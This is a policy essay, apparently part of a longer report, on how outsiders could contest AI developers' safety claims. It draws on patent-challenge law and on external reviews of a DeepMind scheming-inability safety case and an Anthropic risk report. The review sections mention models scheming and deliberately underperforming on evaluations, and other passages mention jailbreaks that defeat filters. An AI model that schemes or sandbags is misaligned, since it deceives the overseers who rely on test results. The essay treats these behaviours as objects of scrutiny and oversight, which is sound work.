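
Joint challenges do best in the table because they also divide the cost of losing. But companies must first agree to cooperate, and American firms have worried that this would break antitrust law. In an old case, Jones Knitting, a court treated companies that joined forces against a patent as a cartel. According to Patent Progress, companies may defend themselves together once a patent owner has sued them, but it is uncertain whether they can legally join forces before then.

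Bounties don't require agreement among rivals. John Thomas proposed them for patents in a 2001 article that Yelderman cites. A patent office could reward people who send its examiners decisive prior art, or a court could reward those who defeat a patent after it is granted.

Under the earlier assumptions for ordinary harm from AI, a challenge costs $2 million and has an even chance of success, so a challenger with nothing else to gain would need a bounty of more than $4 million. The bounty would be worth paying because a win after one year would prevent the second year's harm of $12 million. Ten awards a year would cost about $40 million. Spread over 30 filings, that is about $1.3 million per filing, compared with $5 million to examine each one.

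The money for bounties would have to come from filing fees or taxes, because California's maximum penalty of $1 million would cover only a quarter of one bounty, even if the challenger received all of it. The regulator should also set each bounty according to the harm the false claim could do. With a flat rate, challengers would look for the claims that are easiest to defeat.

A public body could also bring challenges itself. In December 1999 the EPO granted a patent with a claim to a method of preparing "a transgenic animal", a phrase that in scientific English includes humans. European law forbids patents on humans. Harhoff and Reitzig explain that the office could not withdraw or correct the patent itself after granting it, so somebody had to file an opposition. An AI regulator that discovers its own mistake should not have to wait for someone else to bring a challenge. Harhoff and colleagues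 raise the possibility of an ombudsman who would oppose patents in the public interest. This would suit claims that, if false, harm everybody slightly but give no one enough reason to challenge them.

### Who would challenge an AI developer

If developers make 600 safety claims a year, as assumed earlier, Europe's overall patent opposition rate would produce about 13 challenges, and the rate for computer technology two. Safety claims about leading models matter more than the average patent, so they could well draw more challenges. But different challengers would contest different claims.

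| Challenger | Reason to act | What it can examine | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Taking customers from a competitor | The public model, with expert staff and ample computing power | Retaliation, or having the same weakness |
| Business customers | Avoiding losses from a faulty model | Their own use of the model | Dependence on the supplier |
| Insurers | Avoiding payouts | Whatever they require before selling cover | They can charge more or exclude the risk |
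| Researchers | Publications and reputation | Public models and documents | Reliance on developers for access, funding or jobs |
| Watchdog groups | Their mission | Public models and documents | Small budgets |
| Employees | Conscience, or a reward | Internal records | Risk to their careers and their shares in the company |

An AI developer's customers are the closest equivalent to companies that pay royalties on a patent. Before 1969, those companies could not dispute the patent. Merges's *Patents, Validity Challenges, and Private Ordering* describes how the Supreme Court ended that rule in *Lear v. Adkins*, partly because it believed that licensees have unusually strong reasons to challenge patents. A legislature could similarly refuse to enforce contracts in which customers promise not to contest a developer's safety claims.

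But a customer's interests may not match the public's. A bank has good reason to contest a claim that a model keeps its data confidential, but much less reason to check whether the model would help a stranger make a biological weapon. It may even welcome weaker filters if the current ones block legitimate work. Insurers also have less reason to challenge claims about catastrophic risks, because their policies would cover little of the damage.

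For the most serious claims, the people most likely to care are therefore researchers, watchdog groups and employees. Public interest groups already challenge patents. Harhoff and Reitzig note that many oppose biotechnology patents to influence what the patent office allows, although they gain no sales by winning. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI was similar. The group could compare the company's published framework with its published account of the release, which cost far less than a long series of tests would have. Watchdogs can check compliance claims this way when the documents are specific enough, but they can seldom afford the testing needed to show that a model has a dangerous ability.

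Researchers can test models, but academic rewards favour novelty. A researcher who shows that a known method of breaking one company's safeguard also defeats another's may struggle to publish the result, even though it could matter as much to a regulator as the original one. Bounties would help because they would pay for a refuted claim whether or not the method was new.

Employees know the most about a developer's safety claims and also risk the most by challenging them. The US government has long paid people who expose fraud against it a share of the money it recovers, up to 30% under federal law. By 2013 it had recovered $27 billion under such provisions, according to Patent Progress. But 30% of California's maximum penalty would be only $300,000, a poor return for an engineer who might lose a career and a large holding of company stock.

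### Rivals with the same weakness

Rival developers are best equipped to test one another's claims, and in one respect they also have better incentives than the five firms in the royalty example. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so each could expect to gain a good share of the customers that a discredited competitor lost. If the free-rider theory is right, they should challenge one another often.

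Rival developers may nevertheless stay silent about a weakness they share. Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak that defeats a competitor's filters. A public challenge would bring the developer $30 million of new business, but there is a 60% chance that the same jailbreak works on its own model, in which case it would lose $60 million once people tried it. The expected loss of $36 million exceeds the gain, so the developer says nothing and repairs its own filters if it can.

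Patent owners behave in much the same way when they can attack each other. Harhoff and colleagues counted groups of three companies in which each held patents that blocked the other two. Where such groups were one standard deviation more common, the chance of opposition was 1.34 percentage points, or 22%, lower. This effect was larger than the free-rider effect in the same study. In electrical engineering, where blocking was most common, the opposition rate was 5.5% in 1990 and halved over about twenty years, while in chemistry it stayed at around 8%.

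AI developers may have even more reason not to challenge each other, because a successful challenge could persuade legislators to regulate the whole industry more strictly. A rival would be most useful for challenging a claim that it is confident it could make truthfully about its own system, such as that a filter covers all traffic. For weaknesses common to every model, the regulator would need challengers who do not sell models.

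### Cheaper challenges and bad ones

AI agents are making some challenges much cheaper. A challenger can use them to try thousands of variations on a jailbreak, or to check a long system card against every version of the developer's framework. In the royalty example, if the cost of a challenge fell from $1.5 million to $300,000, one firm would be willing to challenge alone at odds of 15%, the same odds at which it would join a challenge if all five firms split the original cost. That would largely remove the free-rider problem without any bounty or agreement.

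The saving will be smaller for claims that depend on confidential records, because an agent cannot analyse evidence it does not have. Challengers will also still have to pay people to present the case, and some models will refuse to help break another model's safeguards. The European patent opposition rate did not rise in 2025, although AI can help search for prior art. Oppositions were already cheap, so this is only weak evidence about more expensive kinds of challenge.

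Lower costs also make it easier to bring bad challenges. A competitor might contest a claim just before a product launch to frighten customers, or file fifty agent-written complaints that the developer must answer. Reilly shows in *Patent Invalidation Costs* that even a justified challenge does some harm. The owner may have invested in reliance on the patent, and the mere threat of a challenge can affect decisions about licensing and enforcement. Reilly nevertheless thinks the benefits of removing bad patents usually outweigh this harm. The case for removing a false safety claim is stronger, since a developer has little right to keep profiting from it.

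Evidence from patent oppositions offers some reassurance about bullying. Harhoff and Reitzig found that independent inventors were no more likely than companies to face opposition after accounting for other differences, though they could not rule out that some opponents had acted strategically. The 29% of oppositions that failed outright were not necessarily abusive, because a reasonable challenger can lose.

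A deposit would discourage careless filing if the tribunal kept it only when it found a challenge baseless. It would have to be small enough for a watchdog group to afford, so a large developer would hardly notice it. The tribunal would therefore also need the power to make a competitor that files in bad faith pay the other side's full costs. Applying that penalty to every losing challenger would frighten away the researchers and watchdogs needed to challenge the most serious claims.

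## Giving challengers the evidence they need

Even a well-funded challenger can lose for lack of evidence. Unlike a patent owner, an AI developer does not publish what a reader would need to rebuild its model or repeat its internal tests. A challenger who suspects a safety claim is false may therefore never see the log or test result that would show this.

### What outsiders can test

How far a challenger gets with public access depends on the kind of claim.

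| Claim | What an outsider can test | What needs inside access |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Whether the released model shows the ability | Unreleased models, versions without safeguards, the developer's own scores |
| A safeguard works | Whether it holds up in the public product | Whether it is on for all other traffic |
| The developer followed its framework | Whether its published documents agree with each other | Logs, approvals and the staff who made the decision |
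| The remaining risk is acceptable | Whether the argument is sound | Whether its premises are true |

Released models normally refuse dangerous requests, so an outsider's failure to demonstrate an ability may reflect the safeguards more than the model. Even when safeguards don't interfere, outside tests can be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, the connection that customers use to run a model from their own programs. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not determine an upper limit on its abilities from these tests alone.

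For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic also let METR read the model's reasoning during ten working days of testing. Reasoning can show whether a model is failing a test on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

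The lapse in Anthropic's biology filters, which outsiders could not have detected, also led the company to raise its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, blog post, 2026).

Comparing a company's published documents, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's, will not reveal that the company never carried out a check it reported. Two reviews from 2026, one made with almost no inside access and one with a lot, show how much access can add.

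### A review from public documents

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team used published material.

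DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it understands what it is and the circumstances in which it is running. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both claims are right, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, and DeepMind does not have to prove that the model has no bad aims.

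Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that the group would not adopt the first opinion anyone voiced. Two reviewers then checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and criticising the other's work. The team also made its own list of ways a model used inside Google could cause severe harm, searched for counter-examples, weighed the test results and wrote three opposing arguments. The reviewers aimed to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people defending their own work.

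One objection was that the claim was unclear. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose a definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind also did not describe the system, so the reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and filters. "Internal deployment" might have meant use by some DeepMind staff, or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who maintain products such as Android and Search.

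The reviewers also disputed the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing such harm. The reviewers cited two accidents in which a single bad change passed through normal controls even though nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

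The CrowdStrike example is a good one, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so that example illustrates the mechanism without meeting the definition. DeepMind could also reply that its controls are better than CrowdStrike's were, but it had not published enough about them for the reviewers to judge whether that is true.

The reviewers found that the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably match top humans at stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked this ability in real use. They gave the same two ratings to the corresponding claims about situational awareness. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

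None of this established that the model could scheme. The reviewers could not find out whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or written it only as research. If it was research, some of their objections hold it to a standard it never had to meet. DeepMind may have had the missing risk analysis and system description, but the reviewers had no way to know. They said that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early, for problems they noticed almost immediately, and asked for the missing documents before reviewing it further.

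### A review with internal data

METR had far better evidence when it reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, and read a private version of the risk report. METR produced a review of the report and a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

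Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed the public better than "less than two".

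Anthropic's public statement was probably not false, since its best estimate was below two. But readers did not learn how close that estimate was to two or how unsure the company was. A tribunal that asked only whether the statement was true might have found nothing wrong with it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

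Internal data also changed estimates of progress since then. METR's separate assessment concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised the team. The evidence included an index that combines many benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Scores from unreleased models make that much less plausible, and they raised the estimated speed-up on the index from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

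Readers cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and identify where a redaction mattered.

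Anthropic also controlled what METR looked at. It could decline individual requests, and midway through the review it dropped a planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the public learned only that the check had stopped. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

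### What access changed

| | Review of DeepMind's safety case | METR's review of Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
| Work | About four person-months | About six person-months, including the separate assessment |
| Evidence | Published documents | Internal data, interviews and the private report |
| Main finding | The argument does not establish the claim | The models may already have crossed the early-warning threshold |
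| Left open | Whether the missing analysis exists | How Anthropic divides its computing power |
| What readers can check | Nearly everything | A minority of the key evidence |

The reviews took similar amounts of work, so effort does not explain their different findings. Barrett and colleagues could identify gaps in DeepMind's argument but could not fill them. METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately, which no reading of the public report, however careful, would have revealed.

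Besides access, the companies, claims and reviewers also differed, and METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports before. Access also does not guarantee an answer. When METR reviewed the February report, the non-public material it saw did not make up for the report's weak evidence. METR accepted the "very low" rating partly because of its own later tests and because no one had publicly reported that the model had automated research in a key field. It also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

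Deeper access may leave the public with less to check. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR staff read only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it redacted nothing. Redactions also mattered little, apart from exceptions noted in the text, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic had narrower rights over the November work, which it could redact but apparently not block. Yet its redactions there removed most of the key evidence, probably because METR had seen much more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

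When a developer publishes its safety case, anyone can look for gaps in it with a few person-months of work. Access to the developer's private evidence can then settle whether a particular gap matters. A developer that publishes only its conclusion forces challengers to ask for all of its records, because they cannot tell which ones the conclusion depends on.

### How much access a claim needs

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly concern one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for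 advanced AI in general. For the leading developers, they recommend the second as an early goal, with auditors seeing more non-public information and relying less on the company's word. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

The levels are useful in a challenge because a ruling can be no more certain than the evidence behind it. If a developer chooses which records to hand over, a tribunal can find that those records support the developer's claim, but it cannot rule out that other records contradict the claim. The tribunal should report whether it was able to rule this out. Otherwise a developer could advertise a finding based only on the records it chose as proof that its model is safe.

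Some claims can be checked without deep access. METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Written answers take little effort and expose few secrets, but the developer may be wrong or dishonest. A regulator could reduce that problem by treating the answers as part of the safety filing, so that the penalties for false statements apply to them.

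### Sharing evidence without giving away secrets

When written answers are not enough, the simplest arrangement is to let the reviewer see the evidence on site. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's office, under a strict confidentiality agreement. If information is too sensitive even for that, they suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise it for the auditors. The auditors would then have to trust the AI system, and somebody would have to check that the developer had not chosen one that would make the developer's evidence look better than it is.

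Challengers may also need to keep their tests secret. Suppose a challenger has written 50 questions to test a biology filter. If the developer sees them in advance, it can adjust the filter to catch just those questions. But the developer will not hand its model to the challenger. A neutral laboratory could run the questions on the model, using a computer isolated from both parties, and release only the number of correct answers. After the laboratory has finalized the result, the developer's experts could read the questions and dispute whether they were fair. The laboratory would also have to limit the number of runs, because a challenger who could keep asking questions would gradually learn how the filter works.

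Records need protection against later changes. A developer could compute a fingerprint of each day's logs and file it with the regulator. The fingerprint is a short code that changes completely if anybody alters a single character, and it reveals nothing about the logs. If a challenger later alleges that a filter was off, an inspector can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the filed one to confirm that the log is unchanged. This does not prove that the log was accurate when the developer wrote it.

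The inspector could test accuracy by picking contractor conversations at random and checking whether the filter had processed each one. If the filter had missed 2% of them, a sample of 200 would have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of including at least one miss. If it had missed only one in a thousand, the chance would fall to 18%. The challenger would need to learn only the number of misses, so no customer's conversation would have to leave the building.

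Courts can force parties to hand over records. Patent suits are often between competitors, so American judges commonly issue protective orders that let only outside lawyers and approved experts see the most sensitive material. Experts may have to read source code on a computer with no internet connection. An order can also bar people who have seen a rival's secrets from drafting patent applications in the same field for a time. The equivalent order in an AI case would bar an expert from working for a competing developer.

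This kind of disclosure is expensive. By Lemley's figures, more than half the cost of a typical patent lawsuit came before the end of discovery. Litigants spend much of that money on requests for anything that might be relevant. If the safety filing included an index of evidence, a challenger could ask for one named test or log instead.

It is harder to decide when a challenger may ask for evidence. A developer should not have to open its records to everyone with a suspicion. But if challengers must first prove most of their case, they will never expose a lapse that leaves no public trace. A reasonable rule would require a specific ground, such as a statement from a former contractor or two conflicting published figures, and would then start with the narrowest disclosure that could settle the question. Random audits would be needed to find lapses for which no such ground exists.

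### Why developers limit access

Developers give good reasons for keeping some evidence private. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to give evaluators access similar to an employee's and let them publish their reasoned conclusions.

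Evaluators can also be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for running public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses. If each organisation that held a developer's secrets had a 2% chance of losing them in a year, ten such organisations would have an 18% chance of at least one loss. This risk is a strong argument against sending copies to every challenger, but a much weaker one against inspection at the developer's own office, because no copy leaves the building.

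Some evidence is itself dangerous, such as the correct answers to test questions about pathogens, or an account of how a still-unrepaired safeguard failed. A tribunal can usually rule without publishing these details. For example, it needs to know that a filter let through 12 out of 50 answers, and it needs qualified experts to confirm that those answers were correct, but the public needs only the result.

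Trade secrets are more difficult because disclosing them can also affect safety. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, a reason METR recorded without endorsing. If faster progress is dangerous, publishing methods that produce it could do harm as well as cost the company money. But the same reason could justify redacting almost anything of commercial value, and Anthropic alone decided how to apply it.

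Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to any reliance on evaluators' verdicts at this stage. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that others can cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if people must rely on judgments they cannot inspect. An accountant's opinion is useful to people who never see the accounts because accountants broadly agree on how to check them. AI evaluators do not yet agree on their methods, so other researchers need to see the evidence to dispute the method used.

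Mowshowitz is more pragmatic. He accepts the redactions if no assessment would have been possible without them, but he also urges Congress to subpoena the full version. A committee of Britain's House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in November, and White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

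The fear of helping competitors is a weaker reason to withhold information from a legislature or regulator than from the public, because legislatures and regulators don't build AI models. Officials could still leak, and a committee may want to publish what it receives. But Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the people they hire to test their security. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

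A regulator could resolve much of the dispute with two rules. A neutral official, rather than the developer, would decide contested redactions. A developer could remove a figure from a public filing only if the rest of the filing still gave a fair idea of how close the company was to its threshold and how sure it was of that. Under the second rule, Anthropic could have kept its internal data secret in August but would have had to write that the speed-up was close to two and might exceed it. For safety cases, Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that a developer that withholds evidence should state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

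Voluntary access also puts pressure on the reviewer. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined a job offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. These are sensible precautions for an evaluator that wants to keep its access, but a challenger trying to prove the developer wrong will rarely be given access voluntarily and needs a legal right to the evidence.

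### Protecting people who test in good faith

Challengers who need only the public model may still lack permission to test it. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get past safeguards, and a company can close the account of anyone who tries and might also sue. Even a small chance of losing access may deter testing by researchers whose work depends on that company's models.

Researchers already have some legal protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal computer-crime law for good-faith security research. But the policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. And because it covers research into security flaws, it may not protect someone who tests whether a model gives dangerous advice.

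Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours, rules that shield good-faith safety researchers and auditors from legal action. Researchers and auditors would be protected only if they followed established good practice, and anyone who caused harm, for example by using the results to attack someone, would still be liable. For people testing a safety claim, good practice could mean staying out of other customers' data, stopping once they have their answer, and reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing anything about it.

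A safe harbour must also prevent the developer from closing testers' accounts. If testers have to register with the developer to get this protection, the developer will know which accounts they use and could apply stricter filters to them than to everyone else. The regulator should therefore keep the list of testers, and give the developer a tester's name only when the developer has suspended that person's account.

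## Setting the rules, forum and remedies for challenges

A challenger with money and evidence still needs a tribunal that will hear the case. A legislature that wants outsiders to contest safety claims has to decide who may do so, on what grounds, by when and at what fee. It must also decide how much challengers have to prove, who will judge the case, and what happens if they win. Patent law contains three different sets of answers to these questions.

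| | European opposition | Inter partes review | US court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can challenge | Anyone | Anyone except the owner | Usually a company the owner has sued or threatened |
| Grounds | Not new, obvious or badly described, among others | Not new or obvious, using patents and publications only | Almost any legal defect |
| Deadline | Nine months after grant | One year after the owner sues the challenger, otherwise none | None while the dispute is live |
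| Official fee | About €900 | More than $50,000 if the office hears the case | About $400 |
| Typical cost to each side | €6,000 to €50,000 | Several hundred thousand dollars | $1.5 million in 2001, often far more now |
| Standard of proof | Usually the balance of probabilities | More likely than not | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Who decides | Three examiners, sometimes with a lawyer | Three administrative judges | A judge or jury |
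| Typical duration | 19 months | About 18 months | Two to three years to trial |
| Result if the challenger wins | The office revokes or narrows the patent | The office cancels the defeated claims | The owner can no longer enforce the defeated claims |

The 18 months for inter partes review covers the decision whether to hear the petition and then the trial. PTAB Open Analytics (2026) calculates a median of 190 days from the petition to that decision, and the trial normally takes up to a year after it.

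### Who may challenge, and on what grounds

An opponent of a European patent does not have to reveal who is paying for the case, so a lawyer can file in their own name for an anonymous client. A similar rule for challenges to safety claims would suit AI researchers who depend on a developer for access, and rivals who fear retaliation. The tribunal would still need to know the client's identity to penalise bad faith.

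American federal courts hear only people with something at stake, which can prevent a challenger who loses at the Patent Office from appealing. The group Consumer Watchdog contested a patent on human embryonic stem cells there and lost. In 2014 a federal appeals court refused to hear its appeal because the group did no work with such cells and the decision had not injured it. The patent's owner could have appealed if it had lost. A watchdog that contested an AI developer's claim could face the same imbalance. The rule binds only federal courts, so a state could allow any losing challenger to appeal to its own courts. The problem does not arise under California's SB 53, since only the Attorney General can sue.

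Narrow grounds cause a different problem by splitting disputes between two forums. Inter partes review excludes some evidence, such as an earlier sale, so a challenger must take that evidence to court. USPTO's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2025), a proposed rule, reports that in more than 80% of reviews the challenger is also disputing the patent in court. After a final decision in the review, the challenger cannot use in court any ground it raised or reasonably could have raised in the review. Some challengers get around this by relying on a physical device instead of the published document that describes it. A tribunal for AI claims could avoid much of this duplication by accepting every kind of evidence, including logs and witnesses, in a single case.

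### Deadlines and fees

A nine-month deadline for challenges encourages competitors to examine a patent early and gives its owner some certainty afterwards. Such a deadline would work badly for safety claims, because the evidence often appears late. If Anthropic had filed a claim about its biology filters on the day the filters' eleven-month lapse began, a nine-month window would have closed while they were still off. Outsiders should be able to contest a claim for as long as anyone relies on it.

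The fee for inter partes review alone would use up much of a small watchdog's budget, and a challenger pays nearly half of it before learning whether the patent office will hear the case. The European fee for opposing a patent is far too low to cover the cost of the work, yet opponents contest only about 2% of patents. A regulator with a few hundred AI claims a year could probably charge a similar fee without attracting more cases than it could handle.

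### How much a challenger must prove

In 2011, in a case brought by the software company i4i, Microsoft asked the Supreme Court to relax the American presumption that a granted patent is valid. Microsoft argued that i4i had sold a program containing the invention more than a year before applying for the patent, and that the examiner had never seen that program. The Court held that Microsoft still needed clear and convincing evidence that the patent was invalid, though a jury could give more weight to evidence the examiner had not seen.

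In inter partes review, the challenger has to show only that the patent is more likely than not invalid. Suppose the evidence makes invalidity 60% likely. The challenger should win at the Patent Office and lose in court, and neither tribunal would have made a mistake. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), a patent owners' group's case for reform, complains that lawyers must argue over the same documents twice under different standards, without contradicting themselves. (The PTAB, or Patent Trial and Appeal Board, is the body of administrative judges who hear these cases.)

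The Patent Office defends the presumption of validity with the example of a patent claim that 70% of experienced practitioners would consider properly granted. If the claim has a 70% chance of surviving one fresh review, it has only a 49% chance of surviving two. The office concludes that without the presumption, even very strong patents would not survive repeated challenges.

This exaggerates the danger, because three judges decide a review, not one practitioner. If each judge independently had a 70% chance of upholding the claim, a majority would uphold it 78% of the time, and it would survive two reviews 61% of the time. Judges who see the same evidence also tend to agree, so a second review would add less risk than this calculation implies. But the office's point still holds for long campaigns, since the claim would survive five independent reviews only 30% of the time.

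Hearing a challenge again also catches more false claims. If 70% of experts would call a safety claim false, it would survive one such panel 22% of the time and two panels 5% of the time. A second hearing may be worthwhile when accepting a false claim could do much more harm than rejecting a true one. A tribunal could refuse to rehear the same evidence but accept a challenge based on new evidence.

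A safety claim that has passed only a formal check deserves no presumption in its favour, so the ordinary standard of proof, more likely than not, is a better starting point. Arguably the developer should have to prove more, because it usually controls all the evidence. The EPO's tribunals have often held parties in that position to a stricter standard. For example, an opponent who says that it sold the invention before the owner applied for the patent may have to prove this "up to the hilt", because the owner cannot check.

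### How the US Patent Office closed its door

A challenger can lose even with favourable rules of proof if the tribunal refuses to hear the case. American patents provide an unusually clear test of this, because the Patent Office began refusing far more petitions in 2025 although Congress had not changed the law.

The Director of the office may turn down a petition even if it is reasonably likely to succeed, often because a court will probably rule on the patent first. Lawyers call this discretionary denial. According to RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion*, acting director Coke Morgan Stewart withdrew guidance in February 2025 that had limited such denials. In March, Stewart began personally deciding whether to deny petitions this way, before judges considered the merits.

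Stewart also added a new reason for refusal, the owner's "settled expectations". IPWatchdog's *Stewart Denies iRhythm’s Bid to Review Decision Scrapping IPRs* (2025) traces it to a June 2025 decision that refused five petitions by the company iRhythm. Stewart considered that once a patent has been in force for more than six years, the owner's expectation of keeping it generally outweighs other considerations. The aim was to encourage companies to challenge patents early.

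That reasoning makes sense for a company that has known about a patent for years, but less than two weeks later Stewart applied it in Dabico, a case about a patent almost eight years old. Jones Day's *USPTO Director Denies IPR Institution Based on Settled Expectations* (2025) notes that there was no evidence the challenger had long known of the patent, and that the two companies were not in court over it. The patent's owner had not made the argument itself. Few companies can monitor the hundreds of thousands of patents the office grants each year, so many will not look closely at an old one until somebody threatens to enforce it.

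The share of petitions that the office agreed to hear fell quickly. The table's fiscal-year figures come from USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026) and include a small number of post-grant reviews, a related procedure for new patents. Fiscal years begin in October. The figures for August 2025 and June 2026 come from Harness IP's *Post-Grant Challenges at the USPTO* (2026), and later figures come from Unified Patents, a company that challenges patents.

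| Period | Institution rate |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 68% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 50% |
| August 2025, the lowest month | 19.4% |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 38% |
| June 2026 | 47.4% |
| July to September 2026 | 57.3% |
| September 2026 | 70.8% |

Most of the refusals were on discretionary grounds unrelated to the strength of the challenge. The Director refused 407 petitions on these grounds between October 2025 and June 2026. Of the 416 that passed that stage, 314 (75%) went ahead.

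Challengers who got a hearing usually won. USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026) counts 244 final decisions from October 2025 to March 2026. The judges cancelled every claim at issue in 149 of them and upheld every claim in 49. The office had agreed to hear most of these cases before its policy changed or early in the change, so the petitions it refused might have done worse, but probably not all of them were weak.

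### Where the challengers went

Companies responded by filing fewer petitions. They filed 131 in January 2025 and 15 in April 2026, the lowest monthly total on record. By September 2026 the number had risen to 37. Patent disputes continued throughout, and patent owners filed 1,166 lawsuits between July and September 2026, the most in any quarter for over a year.

Many challengers turned to ex parte reexamination, an older procedure in which anyone can ask the office to look at a patent again. The challenger submits earlier patents or publications, which the examiner then discusses with the owner alone, so the challenger cannot answer the owner's arguments or question its experts. Harness IP says reexamination is also slower than inter partes review.

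Requests for reexamination reached a record 331 between April and June 2026, then fell to 198 in the next three months. Unified Patents' figures imply that petitions for inter partes review fell by about 750 in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while requests for reexamination rose by about 370, so reexamination replaced about half of the missing petitions. The unit that handles reexamination had 1,354 open cases at the end of September, more than twice as many as in January 2025, and fewer active examiners.

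The recovery in the institution rate is also smaller than it looks. The office decided only 96 petitions between July and September 2026, and September's 70.8% rate represents 17 of 24 petitions. Challengers have probably stopped filing the kinds of petition the Director refuses. This is another selection effect, so a return to 70% would not mean access had returned to its earlier level.

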